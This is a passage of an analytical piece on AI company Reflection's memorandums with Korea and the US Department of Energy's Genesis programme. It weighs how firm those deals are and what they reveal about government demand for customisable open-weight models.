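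Like Reflection's project, the Korean government's own "sovereign AI infrastructure" depends on Nvidia. NVIDIA (2025) announced that the infrastructure would use more than 50,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia also depends on Korea, since SK has agreed to supply it and other large technology companies with $750 billion of memory chips over five years. This gives Korea some bargaining power, although SK holds most of it.

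The model will probably be the first part to go out of date. If the data centre opens in 2028, Beam will be about two years old, and customers will want something better. They will then depend on Reflection to keep publishing new models, which it can do only if it has raised more money by then. If Reflection stopped, the data centre could run another company's open-weight model on the same chips. This benefit of owning the hardware would remain even if Beam turned out to be a poor choice.

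### How firm the deals are

Both deals are memorandums of understanding, which normally record what the two sides intend to do without obliging either to do it. The Pentagon's unpublished agreement may be more binding, but no government is publicly committed to paying Reflection anything.

The Department of Energy does have a binding form of agreement for Genesis work. Its *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026) is a sample contract with blanks for the recipient's name and agreement number. "Other transactions" are contracts that agencies can make outside the usual purchasing rules. An award to Reflection on those terms would be much stronger evidence of demand than the memorandum.

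Companies also provide the government with much of the support for Genesis. In July the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from its partners, including computing, access to models and direct funding. A company may join such a programme to win influence or later business, so its participation doesn't show that the department would pay for its product.

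Even so, the energy deal shows that a second department, besides the Pentagon, is interested in models it can customise. That department's own open-model programme suggests the interest will last whether or not Reflection is the supplier.

The Korean deal is weak evidence of what American agencies want for themselves, since none of them would use the data centre. Lutnick's support fits the White House's hope that American open models will become global standards. The deal isn't yet proof of demand from the Korean state either, because the partner that signed is a retailer and no Korean agency seems to have committed to using the cloud.
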